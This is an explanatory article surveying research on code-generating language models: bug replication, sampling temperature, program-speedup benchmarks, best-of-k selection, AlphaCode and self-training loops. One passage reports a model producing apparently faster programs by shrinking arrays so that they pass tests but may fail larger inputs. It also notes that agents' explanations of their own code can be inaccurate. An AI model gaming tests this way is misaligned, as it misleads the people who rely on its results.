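Some programming mistakes vary from person to person, such as typing a minus for a plus, and a low temperature should remove most of them. Others are shared by most programmers. If nearly everyone who writes the sum formula in C++ multiplies before halving, forgetting that large numbers will overflow, the model will make the same mistake, and lowering the temperature will make it do so more often.

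In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) collected 546 old bugs from open-source Java projects. They gave seven models the code leading up to each buggy line and compared the line each model wrote next with the original bug and the later fix. On average, a model wrote 151 correct lines and 149 buggy ones. Of the buggy lines, 44 percent were identical to the original bug, and for OpenAI's GPT-4o the figure was 83 percent. In one case, a programmer who needed to read from two paths, `p1` and `p2`, had typed `p1` both times, and GPT-3.5 made the same mistake.

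These lines are unusually hard, and the models are now old. The researchers also judged each line by its similarity to the two versions, without running it. A model may have repeated a bug because many programmers make that mistake, or because it had memorized the old file. Taking the model's most probable answer would not help in either case.

### The likeliest token and the likeliest program

Code has a further complication. A chess move is a few characters long, but a program is hundreds of tokens, and temperature acts on them one at a time. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that this is different from favoring the most probable programs. Suppose a model writes only three programs for the sum task:

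| Program | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The formula | 0.40 | Correct |
| A loop over `range(1, n)` | 0.32 | Wrong, because it leaves out N |
| A loop over `range(1, n+1)` | 0.28 | Correct |

The model is right 68 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, but never at a temperature near zero. Near zero, it starts a loop because the loops have a combined probability of 0.60, and then it writes the wrong ending, which is more likely than the right one. It never writes the formula, even though the formula is the most probable whole program.

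The alternative is to sharpen the probabilities of whole programs:

$$\pi_\alpha(x) = \frac{p(x)^\alpha}{\sum_{x'} p(x')^\alpha}$$

where $p(x)$ is the model's probability for the complete program $x$ and a larger $\alpha$ means more sharpening. With $\alpha = 4$, the model in the example would be right 75 percent of the time. The corresponding token-by-token temperature, 0.25, would give 47 percent.

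Nobody can list every possible program, so Karan and Du approximate this with a method called Markov chain Monte Carlo. It picks a random point in a draft, has the model rewrite everything after that point, and decides whether to keep the new version based mainly on the probability the model assigns to it. The method uses no tests or further training. On mathematics problems, it used about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

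On the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, the base model Qwen2.5-7B solved 54 with ordinary sampling, 86 at a low temperature and 102 with the whole-program method. Most of that improvement came from lowering the temperature. The result doesn't show that the model outperformed the people who wrote its training data, because no one knows how they would have scored.

*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) measures how temperature affects performance on mathematics problems (MATH500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). In the table, instruct models have had further training to follow requests.

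| Model | Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | Karan and Du |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | Karan and Du |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 39.0% | 63.1% | Talwar and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA | 28.6% | 31.4% | Talwar and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH500 | 73.1% | 75.4% | Talwar and colleagues |
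| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPQA | 35.9% | 35.1% | Talwar and colleagues |

The gains are large on tasks where the model could often answer correctly but strays into errors. They are small on the four-option science questions, where the base model barely beats guessing. The instruct version of Qwen gains little even in mathematics, probably because its later training had already concentrated its probabilities on fewer outputs.

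Talwar and colleagues doubt that the whole-sequence method works for the reason its inventors give. They found that such methods mostly keep the most probable drafts, and that a much simpler procedure often does as well. For the instruct version of Qwen, drawing several answers at a low temperature and keeping the one with the highest average probability per token scored 77.0 percent on MATH500, against 76.9 for a faster method related to Karan and Du's. They did not test code, so their explanation may not fully account for the rise from 86 to 102 problems on HumanEval.

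They also trained models to match the sharpened distribution closely, and the base version of Qwen ended up giving answers that were far too short. Every additional token multiplies a text's probability by a number no greater than 1, so short texts tend to be more probable. For example, a correct program of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of 12 percent. An unfinished stub of five tokens at 0.7 each has 17 percent, so a method that looked only for the most probable program would choose the stub.

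## What have code models trained on human examples produced?

In the most direct test, Shypula and colleagues (2023) showed models many human programs in slower and faster versions, then asked them to speed up programs they had not seen. None of the models matched the average speedup achieved by human programmers when given one attempt per program, but several clearly beat it when given eight attempts and the fastest was kept.

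### Learning from 78,000 human improvements

The programs came from CodeNet, a public collection of answers to programming-contest problems. Contestants often submit several working answers to the same problem. Shypula and colleagues paired each answer with any later one by the same person that cut the running time by more than 10 percent. This gave them 77,967 pairs of C++ programs from 1,474 problems for training. They kept 978 pairs from 41 other problems for testing.

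In the test, a model received the slower program and had to write a faster one. Its version had to pass every unit test, typically about 100 per problem. If it failed a test or ran more slowly than the original, it scored a speedup of 1, as if the programmer had made no change. The researchers timed everything on a simulated processor because timings on real machines vary from run to run.

The programmers' own later versions were 3.66 times as fast on average. The table compares this with the models' average speedups.

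| Model | Training on the pairs | Speedup, one attempt | Correct, one attempt | Speedup, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | None, but told to reason first | 1.32 | 63% | 1.58 |
| CodeLlama 13B | None | 1.00 | 10% | 1.03 |
| CodeLlama 13B | All pairs | 1.52 | 55% | 2.71 |
| CodeLlama 13B | All pairs, with speed tags | 2.95 | 39% | 5.65 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4,085 of the best pairs | 2.70 | 59% | 6.74 |
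| GPT-3.5 | The same, plus synthetic pairs | 3.02 | 62% | 6.86 |

CodeLlama, an open model from Meta, gives cleaner evidence about imitation than GPT-3.5 does, because the researchers started from CodeLlama's base model, while GPT-3.5 had already been through OpenAI's later training.

Without examples of programs paired with faster versions, even GPT-4 rarely made a program much faster. When the researchers searched the training set for the four most similar programs and put them in the prompt with their faster versions, GPT-4's speedup rose to 2.53 times on one attempt and 3.93 times with the best of eight. The models seem to have needed examples of this skill, either in training or in the prompt.

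### Asking for ten out of ten

The speed tags nearly doubled CodeLlama's result on a single attempt. Shypula and colleagues made the tags by ranking all the solutions to each training problem by speed, then labeling the fastest tenth "10/10", the next tenth "9/10", and so on. During training, the model received the slow program and the tag before it predicted the faster program. At test time, the researchers always asked for 10/10.

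Suppose 100 people have solved the sum task, 70 with the loop and 30 with the formula. All ten programs tagged 10/10 use the formula, so a perfect imitator that sees this tag writes the formula every time, instead of 30 percent of the time. The general rule is

$$p(y \mid x, \text{10/10}) \propto p(y \mid x)\; p(\text{10/10} \mid x, y)$$

where $x$ is the slow program and $y$ is a possible replacement. The first factor on the right is plain imitation. The second is the chance that a program like $y$ earns the top tag, so the model has to learn what makes a program fast.

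This is still imitation training, since the loss only rewards reproducing human programs, but the labels, which come from timing the programs, change what the model imitates. An untagged model is trained to match the average of everyone who improved a program, while the tagged one is trained to match the average of the fastest tenth. Because different people write the fastest programs for different problems, the tagged model could in principle outperform every individual programmer over a range of tasks. On any one problem in the training data, though, its target is no faster than the best human solution.

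A single tagged attempt by CodeLlama beat the best of eight untagged attempts, 2.95 to 2.71, but correctness fell from 55 to 39 percent. Shypula and colleagues suspect that asking only for 10/10 leaves the model too few kinds of program to choose from. When they took six attempts from a smaller tagged model, splitting them equally among 10/10, 9/10 and 8/10 raised the share of programs with at least one correct version from 60 to 64 percent.

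The synthetic pairs helped much less. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to write new programs and a fine-tuned copy to speed them up, then kept 1,485 pairs in which the second program was at least five times as fast. Adding these to the training data raised the single-attempt speedup from 2.70 to 3.02. Adding a similar number of human pairs instead made single attempts worse, so the gain did not come from more data alone.

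### How fair is the human average?

The programmers' average speedup of 3.66 includes only successes, because a pair entered the data only if the later program was correct and clearly faster. The models' averages also include their failures, which count as speedups of 1. Tagged CodeLlama's single attempts were correct 39% of the time and had an overall average speedup of 2.95, so the correct ones averaged about 6.1 (0.39 × 6.1 + 0.61 × 1 ≈ 2.95). For the best version of GPT-3.5, the average when correct was about 4.3. Both models beat the programmers on this comparison, but a model may get programs right more often when they have an obvious flaw to remove, which would inflate its average.

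The contestants may also not have been trying very hard for speed. A contest answer only has to finish within the time limit.

Shypula and colleagues examined 120 of GPT-3.5's improvements by hand. About a third of the changes were to the algorithm, and about a quarter were to input and output, often replacing standard C++ functions with faster ones from C. One contestant's program found a number by counting up to it from minus one million, and the model used the number directly. Another sorted two lists only to read one extreme value from each, and the model found both values in a single pass. Good programmers know all these tricks, and the model did better by applying them where the contestants had not.

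### A margin of 0.8 percent

The study's most ambitious claim is that its best GPT-3.5 model beat the fastest human programs on average. The researchers took 40 attempts per test program from the model and kept the fastest correct program for each problem. These programs had an average speedup of 9.64, compared with 9.56 for the fastest human programs out of 118,841 accepted answers.

That margin could come from a single problem. The 978 test programs cover 41 problems, an average of about 24 programs each. If the model tied with the best human on 40 problems and reached a speedup of 12.8 instead of 9.56 on the other, the overall average would rise by the full 0.08.

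Some of the improvements may also be spurious. In 10 of the 120 cases examined, the program ran faster because the model had shrunk the arrays, so the program may fail on inputs larger than those in the tests. People can use the same trick, so this doesn't prove that the model's lead is false.

It is still impressive that a model matched the best of so many people on problems outside its fine-tuning data. But GPT-3.5 may have been trained on those problems before it was fine-tuned. CodeNet has been public since 2021, and OpenAI has not published the model's training data.

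Later studies have used different tests for the same task. *PerfCoder* (2025), which trains models to speed up programs, uses the same 978 programs with 20 tests each. *ECO* (2025), which uses prompts rather than training, calls the spread of programs across problems severely imbalanced and uses a balanced set of 255 programs with 10 tests each instead. A program that fails on 2 percent of inputs would pass 104 random tests 12 percent of the time, 20 tests 67 percent and 10 tests 82 percent. Speedups from these studies are therefore not directly comparable with the 2023 results. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) describes the original benchmark as a test of single functions and tests whole applications instead.

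### Bugs in the prompt

Shypula and colleagues used the prompt to steer a model toward the best code it had seen. A prompt that contains buggy code can instead make a model's code worse. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found this in Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on public code. When the prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of, even if the prompt also told it to write correct code. The gap between what it wrote and what it could write grew with model size.

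*Inverse Scaling* (2023) notes that the larger models still wrote more correct code overall. It attributes the growing gap to unwanted imitation, the same effect as in the earlier example of careful and careless authors.

A second explanation is that models fail to detect the bug. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested four small models on HumanEval problems. The models solved 41 to 55 percent when given a correct beginning for the program, but only 0.5 to 3.1 percent when the beginning contained a potential bug. Even with no beginning, they solved 3.9 to 9.3 percent. The researchers suspected that the models missed small changes and continued with the most common code.

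Current systems are much stronger, but they still have the problem. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested coding agents, which are models that can explore a project, edit its files and run its code. They chose 20 places in real C and C++ projects where programmers had once made a memory error that could crash the program. They removed the code at each place and asked an agent to write it again. Each task had two versions, one in which similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary safety check and one in which it did not.

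All five agents, which included GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote less secure code in the second version. Their success rates fell by an average of 35 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 91 to 42 percent. Telling the agents to follow the project's style made the drop larger. Warning them about bugs in existing code, or reminding them about security, reduced it to between 11 and 32 points.

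The effect was much smaller when agents wrote a new web application beside unrelated ones. Insecure neighboring applications lowered the share of correct and secure programs by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with having no neighboring applications, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. The agents imitated good code as well as bad, and in these tasks the warning weakened both effects.

Afterwards, the researchers asked three of the agents to review their own vulnerable code. The agents identified the specific bug in 64 to 76 percent of cases. When asked instead why they had written the code that way, they said in at least 75 percent of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere. Most of these failures therefore don't look like simple ignorance. But asking for a review may prompt a check the agent would not otherwise make, and a model's account of its own reasons can be wrong.

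This is strong evidence that surrounding code influences current agents, but weaker evidence about why, because developers train such agents with reinforcement learning as well as imitation, and users usually want agents to follow a project's conventions. In the C and C++ tests, a program passed if the project compiled and one known crash no longer occurred, so it could still have had other faults.

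### Memorized bugs and common mistakes

In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) examined how far memorization explains repeated bugs. They searched Stack v2, a public code collection used to train the open models they tested, for 16,899 one-line bugs from Java projects and their fixes. Neither the bug nor the fix appeared for 67 percent of the pairs, only the fix for 14 percent, and only the bug for 7 percent.

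Given the code before the buggy line, the models reproduced the bug much more often than the fix. This happened even when neither version was in the training data, so memorization cannot fully explain it. Memorization does seem to contribute, because the models reproduced bugs most often when the training data contained only the buggy version. Training data that contained only the fix helped very little.

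The models do better when judged by their probabilities than by their output. One of them, StarCoder2-7B, had lower perplexity on the fix than on the bug in 57 percent of pairs when neither version was in its training data, and in 44 percent when only the bug was.

The comparison is also somewhat biased against the models. A line counted only if it matched exactly, and the fixes tended to be longer than the bugs, which made an exact match less likely. Every bug in the collection had also gotten past at least one programmer. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-4 completed only 12 percent of such bug-prone lines correctly, compared with 30 percent of ordinary lines. The results therefore show which mistakes models tend to share with people, rather than how often models make mistakes in everyday work.

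### How much is copied?

Exact copying of code seems to be rare. Chen and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which fewer than 0.1 percent of Codex's outputs matched code in the training data. The matches were common expressions that appeared there repeatedly. Like the earlier searches for copied strings, this shows only that the text was new.

Comparing what programs do is a stricter test. Shypula and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for programs "as novel as possible," then ran them on many inputs to find any that behaved alike. Of 10,000 attempts, 6,553 produced programs that were not in the researchers' dataset, but these included only 3,314 different behaviors. The researchers compared the programs only with their own dataset, so GPT-3.5's training data may have contained some of the same ideas.

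Another approach is to test models in programming languages that have almost no training text. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) sets 80 problems in each of five obscure languages. One of them, Whitespace, ignores every character except spaces, tabs and line breaks. Befunge-98 programs are laid out on a grid and can run in four directions. GPT-5.4 had the best result in any of the five languages, scoring 11.2 percent in Befunge-98, while models solved all 80 problems in Python.

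The gap suggests that models depend heavily on having seen a language before, but these languages are also hard to use. Brainfuck has only eight commands and no multiplication, and each memory cell holds a number up to 255. The sum from 1 to N passes that limit at N = 23, so even the simple loop needs extra code to carry digits. The benchmark would better separate unfamiliarity from difficulty if it also tested programmers who had just learned the rules.

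Coding agents can sometimes avoid the problem. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) reports that they adapt by metaprogramming, which means writing programs that produce or transform other programs. For example, an agent could write a Python program that prints the Brainfuck code, and so do most of its reasoning in a language it knows well. The tasks are familiar, such as converting Roman numerals, so the agents' success is evidence that they can transfer known methods to a new setting, but not that they can invent new ones.

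### Does predicting one token at a time limit originality?

In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured originality using small artificial tasks, which let them check every output against the training data. In one task, they invented a set of parents, each with many children, and trained models on sequences that named two children and then their shared parent. A model then had to produce new sequences of the same kind. Its score was the share of its outputs that were valid, absent from the training data and different from one another.

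The natural way to write such a sequence is to choose a parent first and then two of its children, but the parent comes last in the text. When a next-token model predicts the parent, it can already see both children and only needs to look up the parent they share. Training therefore does little to teach the model to choose a parent in advance. Instead, the model has to learn separately which children can follow which. With 10 parents who have 100 children each, there are 1,000 parent-child links, but about 100,000 ordered pairs of siblings.

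Code can have the same structure. A programmer may choose a data structure in the first line because of an operation that comes 50 lines later, but a next-token model has to predict that line from only the text before it.

The researchers compared next-token training with a method that also trains the model to predict the whole sequence at once, without seeing the earlier part of the answer. With Gemma, a two-billion-parameter model, the second method scored nearly five times as high on the parent task and on a similar task of finding triangles in a network. Most of the next-token model's failures were copies of training examples rather than invalid sequences. Diffusion models, which start with every token hidden and fill them in over several steps, also scored up to five times as high as a next-token model of similar size.

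Nagarajan and colleagues present this as an inefficiency, not an absolute barrier, and expect the gap to shrink with more training data. The alternatives also imitate, since they learn to reproduce the same examples. The experiment therefore shows a weakness in one way of imitating, but doesn't settle how original imitation in general can be.

It is also very different from programming, because the tasks use abstract graphs and a new answer only has to follow the same pattern as the training examples. When the researchers tried the method on news summaries, larger models gained only slightly in variety, and on one of the two datasets the gain was not always noticeable. They did not test reinforcement learning or models that write out their reasoning first. A model that can write a plan before its program could choose the parent before naming the children, although the researchers doubt that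 spelling out every possibility would be practical when there are very many.

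## How much is gained by testing many attempts and keeping the best?

If a model writes an excellent program once in a thousand attempts, someone who asks once will probably not see it, but someone who tests k attempts and keeps the best (best-of-k) probably will if k is large enough. Selection drops the common bad programs and keeps the rare good ones, so the output no longer follows the distribution the model learned, and the proof that an imitator cannot beat its best source no longer applies.

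### The chance of at least one success

Suppose each draw solves a problem with probability $p$, and the draws are independent. All $k$ draws fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.001$, a thousand draws give the 63 percent chance mentioned earlier. With $p = 10^{-12}$, the chance is one in a billion, and reaching 63 percent would take about a trillion draws. Someone who tries each problem once or twice will see no difference between the two cases.

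In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) use pass@k to measure what a model could solve, rather than how useful it is in practice. They note that even random tokens would succeed with an astronomically large $k$, so the measure is meaningful only for values of $k$ that are feasible to run.

To estimate pass@k, researchers usually draw $N$ programs, count the $C$ that pass, and calculate the chance that a random set of $k$ of them contains at least one success:

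$$1-\binom{N-C}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

If 3 of 10 programs pass, the estimated chance that at least one of five draws passes is 92 percent. Putting 0.3 into the first formula instead gives 83 percent, and this shortcut underestimates the chance on average.

The average success rate on a set of problems doesn't reliably predict how much extra attempts will help. If a model solves each of two problems 25 percent of the time, ten independent attempts at each will solve 94 percent of them on average. If it solves one problem half the time and the other never, its average success rate is also 25 percent, but ten attempts at each will solve only about 50 percent.

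Brown, Juravsky and colleagues measured this gain in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). On CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02 percent with one attempt and 7.1 percent with 10,000. The Pythia models solved none even with 10,000 attempts, perhaps because their training data contained less code. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from Python projects, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9 percent with one attempt to 56 percent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 percent with one attempt.

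*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) fits a curve to the same SWE-bench data and finds that the share of problems still unsolved after $k$ attempts falls roughly in proportion to $k^{-0.12}$. At that rate, doubling the number of attempts removes 8 percent of the remaining failures, and halving the failures takes about 320 times as many attempts.

### How far selection can move a model

For best-of-k to choose a program, that program has to appear among the $k$ draws. Selection can therefore make no program more than $k$ times as likely as it was in a single draw. A related bound limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected programs and the model's ordinary ones:

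$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \ln k - \frac{k-1}{k}$$

To derive the right-hand side, we rank all possible programs from worst to best and give each draw a position $u$ between 0 and 1 in that ranking. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere, while the best of $k$ draws has density $ku^{k-1}$. We then average the logarithm of this density over the selected programs.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the divergence formula, which many researchers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The bound is close when the model rarely writes the same thing twice. If a model has just two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, however many draws there are. In the sum task, where the model writes the summation formula 30 percent of the time, the limit is about 1.20.

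The bound is about 2.7 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) for $k = 40$, the number of attempts in Shypula and colleagues' comparison with the fastest human programs. At that bound, the selected programs become about 15 times as likely, measured by the geometric mean. For a million attempts, the bound is 12.8 nats. Making a program with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ nearly certain would take 69 nats.

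These bounds limit how rare a program can be if sampling is to find it, but they don't limit how good it can be. If a model gives a thousandth of its probability to a program that is faster than any in its data, drawing 3,000 programs and timing them will find it 95 percent of the time. Selection can therefore reach sense 4, beating the best solution in the data, if the model has generalized well enough to give such a program a realistic chance of being drawn.

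### When checking is easier than writing

Selection is worthwhile when a good verifier is easier to build than a good program. Yudkowsky's list of primes is one example, since multiplying is much easier than factoring. *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better* (Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai, 2022) gives another, in which the task is to find a text that reads the same in both directions and contains exactly 4,600 copies of each of three given strings. Checking an answer only requires reversing the text and counting, while finding one requires the idea of writing out all the copies and then adding their mirror image.

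Most programming tasks don't come with such a complete check, and wrong programs can pass the unit tests. The team behind AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, checked by hand a sample of programs that had passed every test. About 30 percent were wrong on HumanEval and 60 percent on another set, APPS. The team's own set, CodeContests, has about 200 tests per problem, which reduced the figure to 4 percent, but another 42 percent were too slow.

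Tests also reject good programs. Brown and colleagues found that for 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, the tests rejected at least one solution that the collection lists as correct. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3 percent of the problems had tests that gave different results for the same program.

More draws do not fix a weak test. Suppose a model writes a correct program once in a thousand attempts and a wrong program that passes the tests once in a hundred. Only one passing program in 11 is then correct, whether the model makes a thousand attempts or a million. (Ways to detect a fooled test come later.)

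Without any tests, most of the benefit can disappear. On a set of math problems, Brown and colleagues found that going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. But when they chose one answer per problem, by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the largest improvement in the share solved was from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

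When tests are missing, a model can write them itself. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) pools such tests and keeps the program that passes the most, but warns that this works only if the tests are correct and separate good programs from bad ones. A model that misreads the problem may well make the same mistake in its tests.

For some qualities, checking code is about as hard as writing it. A design's quality often shows only when someone has to change the program months later. Security is hard to check because an attacker needs only one harmful input, and tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought of.

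### AlphaCode and an olympiad medal

DeepMind's AlphaCode was the first well-known demonstration of selection on a very large scale. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained models of up to 41 billion parameters on public code and then on contest problems with human answers. For each new problem they sampled up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. They discarded about 99 percent for failing the few example tests in the problem statement. They then ran the remaining programs on new inputs written by a second model, grouped those that gave the same outputs, and submitted one program from each of the largest groups, up to ten in total.

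In ten Codeforces contests, AlphaCode's average position was 54.3 percent of the way down the ranking. On a separate set of 117 problems, its best version solved 21.0 percent when it generated 1,000 programs per problem, 26.2 percent with 10,000, 31.8 percent with 100,000 and 34.2 percent with a million. When the researchers picked ten programs to submit at random instead of filtering them, generating more programs made almost no difference.

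AlphaCode's training included GOLD, a form of reinforcement learning from fixed data, so it was not purely an imitator. But with filtering, a smaller model fine-tuned with plain next-token prediction still raised its score from 6.7 percent at a thousand draws to 19.6 percent at a million. Adding GOLD to a version that already had several other improvements raised the score at a million draws only from 23.2 to 24.2 percent. Most of the gain therefore came from drawing many programs and filtering them.

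Testing many attempts and keeping the best did not make AlphaCode better than the best programmers whose code it was trained on, since it ranked near the middle of contestants. *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (Lertbanjongngam, Chinthanet and colleagues, 2022) found that its programs took as much time and memory to run as human code, or more. AlphaCode's filter checked for right answers, so there was little reason to expect unusually fast programs.

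A more recent system did much better. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, on the problems of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics. They generated 5,000 programs for each of the 39 parts of the contest and submitted at most 50 per problem, the same limit contestants had. The system scored 446.75 out of 600, which would have earned a gold medal. The best silver medalist scored 436.72 and the winner 591.23.

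The result depended heavily on how the researchers chose among the programs:

| How they chose from the same 5,000 programs | Score |
|---|---|
| At random | 300.10 |
| Largest groups first | 299.87 |
| Tournament between groups | 446.75 |

AlphaCode's method of starting with the largest groups was no better than chance here. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) shows that this method in effect uses agreement among programs to estimate which one is correct. Correct programs are rare on olympiad problems, so the largest group is often wrong. In the tournament, gpt-oss-120b compared programs from different groups in pairs, with ten matches for each group. Its judgments were evidently a better guide to which program was correct than how often it wrote each one.

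The model used about 7.3 billion tokens to write the programs and about as many to judge them. The gold-medal score comes from a single run, and its margin over silver was only ten points. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-120b with reinforcement learning, so the result shows what selection can add to a strong model but provides little evidence about imitation alone.

### Training on the programs that pass

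Picking the best of many attempts doesn't change the model, so the whole search has to be repeated for the next user. One remedy is to train the model on the programs that the verifier kept. *Selective Left-Shift* (2026) describes this as spreading the computation used in the search over all future requests.

Haluptzok and colleagues gave an early demonstration with programming puzzles, in which a short Python function checks whether an answer is right. Their loop has four steps:

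1. The model reads some existing puzzles and writes new ones. Simple filters remove duplicates, invalid code and puzzles with trivial answers.
2. The model tries to solve each new puzzle, with 128 attempts.
3. A Python interpreter runs the attempts, with a limit of one second each. The researchers keep up to eight correct solutions per puzzle, choosing the shortest.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the puzzles and solutions they kept, and can then start again.

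The last step is still imitation training, and only the source of the examples has changed. The researchers ran the loop twice with GPT-Neo, an open 2.7-billion-parameter model, and also fine-tuned it on puzzles from the stronger Codex. They then tested it on 228 human-written puzzles.

| Fine-tuning data | Did the interpreter check it? | Solved within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.5% |
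| 635 Codex solutions to human puzzles | Yes | 10.5% |
| A million pairs from GPT-Neo itself | Yes | 20.6% |
| A million pairs from Codex | No | 21.5% |
| A million pairs from Codex | Yes | 38.2% |

GPT-Neo nearly tripled its score after training on solutions it had written itself. Some of that gain may come from getting used to an unfamiliar kind of exercise. The two Codex rows are better evidence for the value of checking, because the same model wrote both sets and the checked set had slightly fewer tokens. Haluptzok and colleagues did not make this comparison for GPT-Neo's own output, so we don't know how much the filter contributed to its gain.

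In theory, repeating the loop can produce large gains. A model that perfectly imitates the best of eight draws writes the sum formula 94 percent of the time, up from 30 percent. Taking the best of eight draws from that model is the same as taking the best of 64 from the original, and ten rounds correspond to the best of about a billion. But for the loop to reach a program with an original probability of one in a billion, that program has to appear in the first round's training data, which is very unlikely unless the data is enormous.

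Training a model on its best attempts is more promising if the model generalizes from the problems it can already solve. Practice on easier problems might raise its chance of solving a harder one from one in a million to one in a thousand, which makes it practical to find a solution by testing many attempts. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) distinguishes selection alone, which cannot go beyond what the model already writes, from updating the model, which can extend that range. It adds that without a reliable check, updates can also reinforce a wrong answer that most attempts share.

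### Learning from failed programs

Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, tested a loop of this kind on ARC, a collection of puzzles with colored grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some hidden transformation, and the model has to write a Python program that carries it out. For each puzzle, their system SOAR draws 3,000 programs and makes 3,000 attempts to repair earlier ones. (Later sections take up such repeated rounds of search.)

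Most searches found no correct program, which left little to train on, so the researchers also used the failures. A program that outputs the wrong grids for one puzzle is a correct answer to the puzzle whose solution is those grids. Similarly, a loop over `range(1, n)` fails to add the numbers from 1 to `n`, but correctly adds those from 1 to `n − 1`. This gives valid training examples without a person writing them.

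Open models solved 1 to 2 percent of the test puzzles with a single attempt and 14 to 26 percent with search. Four rounds of search and retraining on separate training puzzles added another 10 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model's size. Further training on the test puzzles, without their answers, added 3 to 5 points, and the best final result was 52 percent.

These results are good evidence that retraining can improve on search with a fixed model. The retrained models did better on puzzles outside their training set, so they had not just memorized solutions. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the training rounds used much more computation than a single search. Pourcel and colleagues argue that using more computation for search alone would have brought diminishing returns.

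### Self-improvement as sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models: The Sharpening Mechanism* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical account of how a model can improve by training on its own responses, with no outside verifier. The model scores its responses, for instance by the probability it gives to each complete response. Training on the highest-scoring ones then makes the model more likely to produce the responses it already rated best. This training builds into the model the effect that Karan and Du achieve with extra computation at each request.

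Drawing many responses, keeping the highest-scoring one and fine-tuning on it is provably close to the best possible method of its kind if the original model gives high-scoring responses enough probability. The rarer these responses are, the more draws the method needs, as with pass@k.

For code, the result depends heavily on which score the training uses. In the sum task, training on the model's own score produces the loop every time, as sampling at a low temperature does, while training on measured running time produces the formula.

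*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (Barnes, 2026) provides some evidence that the probability a model assigns to code can be a poor guide to the code's quality. Barnes sampled 64 GPU kernels (small programs for graphics processors) for each of five tasks, and ran the experiment twice. The most probable correct kernel was faster than the standard version in 5 of the 10 cases, and the least probable correct kernel was faster in 8. Barnes suggests this is because ordinary code is more common in training data than expert code. However, the difference could be due to chance in so small a sample, and across all the correct kernels he found almost no correlation between probability and speed.

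### Does a model's own output ruin it?

A well-known objection to such loops is model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on text written by the one before it. Rare content disappeared first, and after several generations the output had little to do with the original text.

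Even a perfect imitator can lose rare programs when it trains on samples of a previous model's output, because a finite sample can miss them. If a program makes up 1 percent of a model's output and the next model trains on 100 samples, there is a 37 percent chance that the program is missing from them. If it is, no later model can learn it from the samples.

The decline was much smaller when Shumailov and colleagues kept a random tenth of the original text in each generation's training data. In the sum task, if every training set includes the ten original programs, the three that use the formula can never disappear.

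A verifier changes the outcome in another way, because it adds information from outside the model. But it helps preserve only the qualities it checks. If it checks the programs' sums but not their speed, then with ten samples per round and no original data, the formula has a 70 percent chance of eventually disappearing, even though every program in the training data is correct.

Filtered training can still narrow the range of programs a model writes. In one of Barnes's runs, which trained on scores rather than by imitation, the share of kernels that were both correct and fast peaked at 42.5 percent after two updates and fell to 36.3 percent after the third. SOAR counters this narrowing by training on a mixture of good and bad attempts. For each puzzle, it takes 25 of the best programs and 25 of the worst, and relabels each with the puzzle it does solve.

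## Can reinforcement learning and self-play teach a model programs it could not write before?

Retraining a model on its own passing programs works only on problems it already solves occasionally. Reinforcement learning starts with the same limit, and researchers disagree about how far past that limit it can take a model. In several studies, it mainly made rare successes frequent. In one controlled experiment, however, a model that had failed all 128 attempts at each test problem learned to solve every problem.

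### How test results change a model

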